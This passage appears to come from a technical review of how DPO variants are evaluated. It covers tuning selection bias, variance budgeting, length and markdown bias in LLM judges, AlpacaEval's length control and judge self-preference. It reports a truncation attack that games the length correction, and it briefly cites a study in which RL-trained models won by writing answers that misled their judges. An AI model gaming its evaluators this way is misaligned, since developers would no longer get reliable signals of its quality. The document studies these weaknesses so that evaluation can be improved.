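SimPO's lead over DPO falls from 10.0 points to 4.8, so more than half of the original lead came from the training schedule and tuning. The final round of tuning added 1.8 points to the 41.9% that DPO had scored after three epochs. That is more than any single component added to DPO except length normalisation, which added 2.4. Of the other five components, one raised the score by 1.0 point and four lowered it by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

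The training data can matter more than the variation between runs or the tuning budget. Using DPO and the same prompts, Melikidze and colleagues found that the gain on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 2 to 32 points depending on how they selected answer pairs. If a new loss is trained on better pairs than the loss it is compared with, it will look good regardless of how much the loss itself contributes.

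### The best of 24 equal settings

Tuning creates a second problem even when no setting is better than any other. Suppose a group trains 24 models with different settings, all equally good, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise. The best score lies below some value x only if all 24 do. If Φ(x) is the probability that one score is less than x standard deviations above the mean, this has probability Φ(x)²⁴. It equals one half at x = 1.90, so the best score is usually almost two standard deviations too high. For m settings, the average is

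$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, m\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx,$$

where φ is the density of the normal curve. For m = 24 the integral is 1.95. With the standard error of 1.27 points from the running example, the winner scores about 2.5 points above its true value. If the group tunes its new method this way and runs DPO once, it will on average report a gain of 2.5 points from a method that is no better.

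| Settings tried | Bias in standard deviations | Independent noise (points) | Correlation of 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The last column is more realistic because all the models answer the same prompts. If the benchmark happens to have many prompts that suit the SFT model, every setting's score rises together, and this shared shift cannot affect which one wins. If any two scores have correlation ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ of the variance is specific to each setting, so the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The shared part is still an error in the winner's score, but comparing the winner with a rival on the same prompts removes much of that error.

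Variation between runs is not shared in this way, so all of it adds to the selection bias. Checkpoints from a single training run are more alike than models from separate runs, so choosing the best of 15 checkpoints usually produces less bias than choosing the best of 15 such models. The bias is also smaller if some settings are clearly worse, because they are unlikely to be chosen.

### Separate prompts and equal budgets

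The usual remedy is to choose settings by win rate on a separate set of development prompts and to use the benchmark only for the final comparison. Zhao and colleagues instead made several of their choices using AlpacaEval 2 itself. They also had a second judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, score the models, which guards against the quirks of GPT-4 Turbo. But because the second judge scored answers to the same prompts, it does not correct for settings that did well on those prompts by chance.

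A development set corrects only part of the bias, because the winning checkpoint may come from a lucky training run and the final test uses that same checkpoint. With 24 equally good settings, a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.7 points and another 0.9 points of noise from prompts and answers, the winner would still score about 0.8 points above its method's average on fresh prompts. That advantage is real for a developer who plans to release the checkpoint, but a researcher who claims that the method is better should retrain with the chosen setting and new seeds, and report the average of those runs.

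Averaging over checkpoints can also reduce the influence of a lucky stopping point. Wang compared two training runs on a set of software tasks and averaged the results for each question over five consecutive checkpoints. The better run's lead rose from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5 because averaging removed much of the random variation in the answers. The comparison still had only one run per side, so it could not show how much the result would change with retraining.

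Each method should also have the same search budget, measured in training runs or computing time. If the new method gets 24 tries and DPO gets five, selection bias favours the new method by about 1 point, assuming independent noise. Equal budgets roughly cancel the bias if the scores are about equally noisy and the ranges searched suit each method.

Results at a single budget still don't show how much tuning a method needs. Researchers can instead report the expected best score after one try, two tries and so on. This takes no extra training because they can average over random subsets of the settings they have already run. For the five β values in the SamPO paper, one random choice gives an average length-controlled win rate of 29.5%. The best of two averages 30.9%, the best of three 31.8%, and the best of all five is 33.1%. The same calculation for DPO would show whether SamPO is better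 at every budget or only at larger ones.

Researchers in other fields reached these conclusions earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran the same algorithm with different random seeds and showed that two five-run averages could differ enough to look like results from different algorithms. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues found that most of the generative adversarial networks (GANs) they tested, which learn to produce images, reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. Lucic and colleagues recommended comparing results at a fixed computing budget. Zhao and colleagues modelled RainbowPO on Rainbow, a 2018 study that combined and compared improvements to one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

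### Dividing a budget between runs, prompts and answers

Suppose a group trains each of two methods S times, then collects K answers to each of n prompts from every checkpoint. A score is the sum of the method's average, a shift that belongs to the run, an effect of the prompt and the luck of the answer. Averaging over runs reduces the run shifts. It does not reduce question noise, because every run faces the same prompts. Answer noise is new in each of the nKS answers. The variance of the difference between the methods is therefore approximately

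$$\text{Var}(\bar{B}-\bar{A}) \approx \frac{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2}{S} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{nKS}.$$

Here τ² is the run variance of each method. As before, ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between average scores, and σ² is answer noise. The formula leaves out a smaller term, which shrinks as 1/(nS), for runs that do unusually well on particular prompts.

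In the running example, the difference had a variance of 1.6 squared points with one answer to each of 805 prompts. If 0.4 of this is question noise and 1.2 is answer noise, the difference has the standard errors shown in the table, in points, for two values of τ. The last three designs each use five times as many verdicts as the first.

| Design for each method | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
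| 1 run, 805 prompts, 1 answer | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 1 run, 805 prompts, 5 answers | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| 1 run, 4,025 prompts, 1 answer | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| 5 runs, 805 prompts, 1 answer | 0.81 | 0.91 |

If retraining hardly changes the results, the verdicts are best used on new prompts. But the measurements above do not rule out a τ of 0.7. At that value, extra runs are the best use of the verdicts, and the error of a single-run comparison cannot fall below 0.99, however many prompts or answers are added.

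Extra runs are expensive, though. One epoch on an 8-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on eight GPUs in the SamPO experiments. Let c be the cost of a training run divided by the cost of one evaluation pass, meaning one judged answer to each prompt. For a fixed benchmark, the total error is smallest when

$$K \approx \sqrt{c \times \frac{\text{answer noise}}{\text{run variance}}},$$

with both variances taken from the formula at S = K = 1. For τ = 0.7 and a training run that costs as much as ten passes, K is √(10 × 1.2/0.98), or about 3.5. A budget worth 56 passes per method then pays for four runs with four answers per prompt, and the standard error is 0.85. Spending the same amount on one run with 46 answers per prompt gives 1.19. If the group can find more prompts of the same kind, it should use them in place of repeated answers. Four runs with one answer to each of 3,220 prompts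 cost the same and bring the error down to 0.65.

With only a few runs, the estimate of run variance is so uncertain that an interval of two standard errors is too narrow. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of models that describe limb movements, pairs three runs of a new method with three DPO runs that have the same seeds. For the interval around the mean difference, it correctly uses a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares models before and after DPO for each of five seeds. The mean gain was 0.089 with a standard deviation of 0.010, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.077 to 0.101. Both intervals cover only the variation between training runs scored on the same test items, so they leave out noise from the choice of items.

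Pairing by seed is less useful than pairing by prompt. Even when two methods receive the same data in the same order, their scores may vary independently from seed to seed. With three seeds per method, a paired test has only two degrees of freedom, while an unpaired test has four, so the paired interval is narrower on average only if the correlation between runs with the same seed exceeds about 0.6.

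## Length and style bias in judge scores, and the corrections for it

Extra prompts, answers and training runs reduce random error, but not an error that the judge makes in the same direction on every prompt. If a judge scores long answers too highly and a new loss function makes a model wordier, the new loss function will win every rerun with a small p-value.

### Three biases and how to measure them

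Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. An experimenter can measure it by showing the judge two identical answers, or by showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Arena-Hard uses both orders and AlpacaEval randomises the order, so the bias does not consistently favour one model.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are no better. AlpacaEval measured it roughly by counting how often a judge picked the longer of two answers that differed by more than 30 characters. According to PyPI, the GPT-4 judge from the first AlpacaEval did so 68% of the time, the LMSYS judge 74% and a Llama-3-70B judge 79%. These rates include some correct choices, because the longer answer is sometimes better. A cleaner test is to pad an answer with text that adds nothing and have the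 judge compare it with the original.

Formatting bias concerns markdown, the markup chat models use for headings, bold type and lists. When only one of two answers contained a list, the same GPT-4 judge picked that answer 69% of the time. A cleaner test compares the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Separately, judges may favour answers from models related to them.

### Why preference optimisation lengthens answers

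The preference data already lean towards long answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) compares answer lengths in 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked the answers. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and in the other 223 the lengths differed by fewer than ten words. Without those near-ties, people preferred the longer answer 64% of the time. Labels from models have the same tendency. Reward models also favour longer answers, according to earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

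DPO's loss adds to the effect. The log-ratio g(y) is a sum over an answer's tokens, so an average rise of 0.02 per token adds 10 for a 500-token answer but only 2 for a 100-token one. When the preferred answer is much longer than the other, training can widen the gap between the two log-ratios without the model learning much about the answers' content. Several DPO variants, including SimPO, R-DPO and SamPO, correct for length in the loss.

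If a group chooses its settings using a judge with length bias, tuning can lengthen answers further, and the final benchmark then rewards longer answers again. On the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4. The Mistral model's answers averaged 2,616 characters and GPT-4's averaged 1,365. After length control, GPT-4 had the higher win rate, at 38.1% compared with 30.0% for the Mistral model.

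### One model at 22.9% and 64.3%

To show how much length alone can change a score, Dubois and colleagues varied only the instructions to the evaluated model, GPT-4 Turbo. They told it either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the baseline answers, so its win rate with standard instructions is 50% by definition. The win rate fell to 22.9% with the concise instruction and rose to 64.3% with the verbose one.

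That range of 41 points is about 16 times SimPO's raw lead over DPO in the Llama results table. Part of the range may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. But the weights were the same throughout, and adding a sentence to a prompt requires no preference optimisation.

### Length control, step by step

The length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt:

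$$P(\text{evaluated answer preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{d}{\text{sd}(d)} + \psi\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term, θ, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline model. The second depends on d, the length of the evaluated model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and on φ, which measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The third contains γ_x, the difficulty of prompt x, and ψ, which describes how the model's results vary with that difficulty. Without this term, the regression would treat all prompts as equally hard for the baseline model.

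Dividing d by its standard deviation puts models with different spreads of length on one scale. The tanh function then limits the result to between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline gets 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96, so the second standard deviation adds less than the first.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ_x for all 805 prompts from the whole leaderboard. For each model, they then choose θ, φ and ψ so that the predictions match the judge's probabilities as closely as possible. Because they fit each model separately and keep γ_x fixed, adding a model to the leaderboard does not change existing scores.

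The last step sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the remaining predictions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sigma(\theta + \psi\gamma_x)$$

Suppose the fit gives θ = −0.6 and φ = 0.8, and the prompt term ψγ_x is 0.1 for one prompt. The evaluated answer has 2,600 characters, the baseline answer has 2,000, and the standard deviation of the differences is 600. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the three terms sum to 0.11, which gives a predicted preference of 53%. Without the length term the sum is −0.5, and the length-controlled prediction is 38%. If the evaluated answer had 1,400 characters, the length term would be −0.61 and the full prediction 25%, but the length-controlled prediction would still be 38%.

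The length-controlled win rate is an average of predictions from a model fitted to the judge's verdicts. The judge's verdict on a prompt affects this average only through the fitted coefficients.

The formula also keeps two useful properties of a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the evaluated and baseline models turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing the win rate by answer length would lose both properties.

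### The attack with truncated answers

A developer could exploit the correction by cutting every weak answer to a few characters and leaving the strong ones at full length. Nearly all the losses would then be on very short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length, and removing the length term would inflate the model's score.

To limit this, Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of φ when fitting the regression. The regression then attributes poor results to θ first and uses length only for what remains. When they truncated GPT-4's answers in this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%. Length control raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it. The attack still gains 8.5 points over the raw rate, but anyone who reads the answers would notice it.

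They also tried two simpler corrections. One averages two win rates, one for prompts where the evaluated answer is longer and one for prompts where it is shorter. The same attack gained 40.8 points under this method, because one of the two groups can contain only a few answers. The other correction divides the win rate by a function of the average lengths. It limited the gain to 3.6 points, but correlated slightly less with Chatbot Arena than length control did (0.96 against 0.98).

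### How much of the length effect remains

Length control narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. Results for the other five models are less impressive. The table shows each win rate (%) under the concise and verbose instructions, with the difference in points.

| Model | Raw win rate | Difference | Length-controlled win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 → 51.6 | 9.7 |
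| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7 → 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 → 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 → 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 → 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 → 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 → 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 → 6.8 | 2.3 |

Mixtral's range almost disappears, but Claude 2.1's only shrinks from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grows from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three instructions, relative to the score, fell from 25% to 10%. Part of that fall comes from higher scores, because the same spread in points is a smaller percentage of a higher score. Log-odds, the scale the regression uses, are a fairer measure. On that scale, length control removes about four fifths of GPT-4 Turbo's range, but only about two fifths of Claude 2.1's.

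*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also reports that length instructions raised a length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. Some of this 6-point gain may reflect real differences in content, but the gain is larger than SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO in the Llama table. A method could therefore gain that much just by changing how much a model writes.

### Length as part of quality

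Length control assumes that an answer's length is not itself part of its quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. If people want that information, removing the effect of length also removes credit for a real improvement. A method that teaches a model to explain its reasoning could lose points this way.

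Prompts often don't make clear how long an answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. The paper proposes stating a word limit in the prompt instead of adjusting the score afterwards. For each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, it sets the limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models and uses that answer as the baseline. An evaluated answer that exceeds the limit automatically loses.

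This changes which models do well. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49% of prompts and won 29% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it on 10% and won 39%. The test measures obedience to word limits as well as quality, so it doesn't measure the same thing as AlpacaEval 2, but a DPO variant can't win under a fixed limit by writing more.

### When the lengths barely overlap

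The regression can separate length from quality only if some of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's and some are shorter. Statisticians call this condition positivity, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check it.

Suppose every answer from a model is at least one standard deviation longer than the baseline answer. The tanh term then lies between 0.76 and 1. Ignoring the prompt term, θ = −0.6 with φ = 0.8 predicts preferences between 50% and 55%, while θ = 0.1 with φ = 0 predicts 52% for every answer. The two fits are almost impossible to tell apart on the observed answers, but their length-controlled win rates are 35% and 52%. The penalty on φ favours the second fit, so a model that always gives long answers may receive hardly any correction.

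In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers made its own answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate then looked too high compared with its result on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers. Too little overlap in answer lengths may be the cause, but the paper did not test this. It suggests also prompting such a model for shorter answers, which would supply the missing comparisons between answers of similar length.

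### The error bar on a length-controlled score

The standard error that AlpacaEval prints for the raw win rate does not include uncertainty in the fitted regression, so it should not be reported alongside a length-controlled win rate.

Applying the usual standard-error formula to the 805 adjusted predictions would be worse, because these predictions differ only through the prompt term. If ψ were zero, they would all be identical and the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though θ is estimated from noisy verdicts.

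A rough formula for the correct error comes from ordinary linear regression, where an estimate at zero becomes less certain as the data lie further from zero. If m is the average of the tanh term over all prompts and v its standard deviation, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{length-controlled}} \approx \text{SE}_{\text{raw}}\sqrt{1 + m^2/v^2}.$$

If a model's answers are longer than the baseline about as often as they are shorter, m is near zero and the raw error is about right. With m = 0.6 and v = 0.4, the error is 1.8 times as large, so 1.3 points becomes 2.3. The formula ignores the prompt term and the penalty on φ. The penalty reduces the variance but can bias the score. A bootstrap that refits on each resample avoids this approximation, and papers whose main result is a length-controlled gain of 3 or 4 points should report a bootstrap interval of this kind.

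### Style control on Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard's optional style adjustment comes from a method that LMSYS developed for human votes on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds to the Bradley–Terry model four differences between the answers, namely their length in tokens and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{a_k - b_k}{a_k + b_k}$$

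Here a_k and b_k are the values of feature k for the two answers, and γ_k is its effect on the votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The strengths β estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. With that coefficient, one unit of the normalised length difference raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

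The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These shifts are much larger than the gain a paper usually needs to call a new loss function an improvement.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while LMSYS estimates one effect shared by all models. A shared effect helps with a model that always writes long answers, since other models supply the short ones. But it assumes extra length helps every model equally, although one model may use the space for useful detail and another for padding. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. Working through a reasoning problem step by step, for example, may make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression would count part of that improvement as style.

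### Style against facts and safety

Tone and other aspects of style are harder to count than length and markdown. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied how Arena-Hard judges weigh these aspects against other qualities. They collected answers from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and several other models, then rewrote the judge's instructions so that it graded completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as giving an overall verdict.

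Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score across models. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These figures do not prove that style caused the verdicts, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise that answer's marks on every criterion, and because most models in the experiment had nearly identical safety scores.

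In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues made four altered sets of the best model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge each set.

| Change to every answer | Drop in score, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge lowered its scores far more for sarcasm than for false statements, but the two changes are hard to compare. Sarcasm affects every sentence, while the researchers altered only one fact per answer, and the judge may have missed the error rather than given it little weight. Either way, this is a problem for developers, because the score would barely show that a model had become less accurate.

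Comparing models before and after DPO is more informative for preference optimisation. Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests with known answers and used it to evaluate three SFT models trained on different datasets. Each cell shows the score before and after DPO.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
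| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score for two of the three models, while world knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, more than its 95% margin of 0.5. The changes in instruction following were well within the noise. The 5-point gain in safety on the Magpie model shows that DPO can improve more than style. Readers could not infer the size of these changes, or the loss of knowledge, from the Arena-Hard scores. Each cell has only one checkpoint, and all three DPO runs used the same preference dataset, so other data could produce a different trade-off.

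### Newer judges

The judges in those experiments are all old, and some of their faults are smaller in newer models. *Judging the Judges*, from 2026, tested five models released in 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. A score of +1 means the judge always picked the answer with the feature under test, and −1 means it always picked the other. Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five models.

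| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

There were only 50 padded pairs, so the standard error is as high as 0.14. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama still clearly prefer long answers, but Claude's apparent preference for short ones could be due to chance. When the shorter answer was instead a truncated version of a complete one, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those with a length bias could detect missing content.

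A judge can have no position bias on average and still give unstable verdicts when the answers change places, if the verdicts shift equally often in each direction. On MT-Bench, *Judging the Judges* recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave conflicting verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 33% of pairs. With instructions to reason step by step and grade five criteria, that share fell to 12.5%. Its agreement with people was then 69.5%, compared with 58.0% for a single verdict with basic instructions.

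The tie rule can also lower accuracy. On LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% because it replaced many correct verdicts with ties. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. No method reduced length bias in every judge.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several of them. For comparisons of DPO variants, markdown may now deserve as much attention as length, because AlpacaEval's length control does not adjust for it and preference optimisation can change how often a model uses headings and lists. A researcher can check whether a model's lead comes from formatting by converting both models' answers to plain text, judging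 them again and seeing whether the lead disappears.

### Tastes that people share

Defenders of language-model judges reply that people also like long, well-formatted answers. In the AlpacaEval data, crowd workers picked the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the GPT-4 judge. They picked the answer with a list 61% of the time, compared with 69% for the judge. Votes on Chatbot Arena also show a length effect. If a benchmark is meant to predict what people will choose, only the difference between the judge's preferences and people's is an error, and removing the whole effect of length overcorrects.

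By this standard, the length bias of that GPT-4 judge was small, but the markdown bias of some newer judges is not. *Judging the Judges* had two people compare 30 of its markdown pairs, and they preferred markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judges preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Even if the 60 human verdicts were all independent, their 95% interval would run from about 44% to 70%, so the gap between these judges and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

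It is also unclear which human preferences should count. The AlpacaEval developers suspect that their workers preferred longer answers partly because of how the labels were collected, and they saw the workers favour style over factual accuracy. A person who compares two answers in a minute may reward a confident, detailed error that they would reject after checking it.

Training can also produce answers on which a judge and people disagree, even if they agree on ordinary answers. AlpacaEval at first made no correction for length, because people showed biases similar to the judge's on the answers its creators had analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues found that developers could exploit those biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Preference optimisation can push a model towards whatever its labels reward, and so produce answers well outside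 the range on which anyone has compared the judge with people. Agreement on older answers is therefore weak evidence that the judge will agree with people about a new method's answers.

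## Judges related to the model that supplied the training preferences

Preference labels often come from a language model, and the judge that later scores the trained model is often the same model or a closely related one. For example, Najafi and Fyshe trained on a version of UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, with 61,135 preference pairs. GPT-4 scored the candidate answers in that dataset, and versions of GPT-4 then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. A high score on these benchmarks may therefore mean only that a model has learned what GPT-4 prefers.

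Najafi and Fyshe used GPT-4o mini as one judge and added Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different company. But their main results average the two judges' scores, which hides any difference between them.

### How a labeller's taste reaches the score

Suppose GPT-4 slightly prefers answers that begin by restating the question, while people don't care. Between two equally good answers, GPT-4 picks the one with the restatement 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The ideal solution under the exponential formula behind DPO multiplies the odds of a restatement by 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the SFT model and the baseline answers both restate the question 10% of the time, and nothing else changes, GPT-4 as judge gives these win rates.

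| Model | Answers with a restatement | Win rate from GPT-4 | Win rate from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 10% | 50.0% | 50% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 20% | 51.0% | 50% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 87% | 57.7% | 50% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 100% | 59.0% | 50% |

Giving every method the same labels does not make the comparison fair, because a loss that lets the model drift further from the SFT model can also let it learn more of the labeller's preferences. This can happen in real training too, but to a lesser degree than at the ideal solution, which real training does not reach.

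Replacing GPT-4 with a reward model does not necessarily help. A developer who tries several reward models and keeps the one that agrees most often with GPT-4 selects for GPT-4's idiosyncratic preferences as well as its sound judgements. Training a small judge on a large judge's labels has a similar effect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the large judge, and used the small judges to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Models trained with small judges that reasoned before giving a verdict scored well with gpt-oss-120b and on Arena-Hard, but they did so by writing answers that misled the judges.

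Using a related judge is a reasonable way to compare losses as optimisers, because a judge that shares the labeller's preferences directly tests how well each loss learns them. Zhang and Ranganath's proof allows this, since it does not specify whose preferences a win rate should use. However, such a comparison cannot show that people would prefer the resulting model.

### Self-preference and better answers

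The closest relation is a model judging its own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries considerably more often than the human raters did.

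GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference increased as recognition improved. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though they say that the correlation does not prove it.

A judge may pick its own answer because it is biased towards itself or because the answer is correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations using maths, coding and factual questions with known answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. The first figure is high despite this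 because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one.

A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to spot anyone else's wrong solution, so even the 86% does not prove favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with one from another model and measuring how much the judge's preference changed. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

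The remainder varied widely between judges. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The excess was 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. On the two sets of news articles from the 2024 study, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own by 18 and 23 points, so the earlier evidence for GPT-4's self-preference now looks weak. However, these results depend on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

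The control answers could also come from models in the judge's own family. If a judge favours its whole family, comparing against these answers would cancel part of that preference.

### Same family, same mistakes

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, directly measured judges' preferences for model families. For each of 194 prompts, judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in all.

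Awuni and colleagues measured a judge's bias towards its own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

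Averaged over the four families, judges added 6.7 points for their own family (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect, although the two raters agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Familiarity may explain part of the effect. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity caused the preference, because judges may also assign higher probability to good answers.

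An effect of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval 2's top ten. It matters less when comparing DPO variants trained from one SFT model, because they all belong to the same family. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote and judged AlpacaEval 2's baseline answers, so any self-preference lowers every variant's score. The score may fall less for a variant that learns to write more like GPT-4.

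Models from different companies can also be alike in the mistakes they make. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here c_obs is how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong option, and c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracies would do so. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

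Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. This need not be favouritism, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the evaluated model will mark that mistake as correct. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes it harder to find a judge with independent errors.

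### Preference leakage

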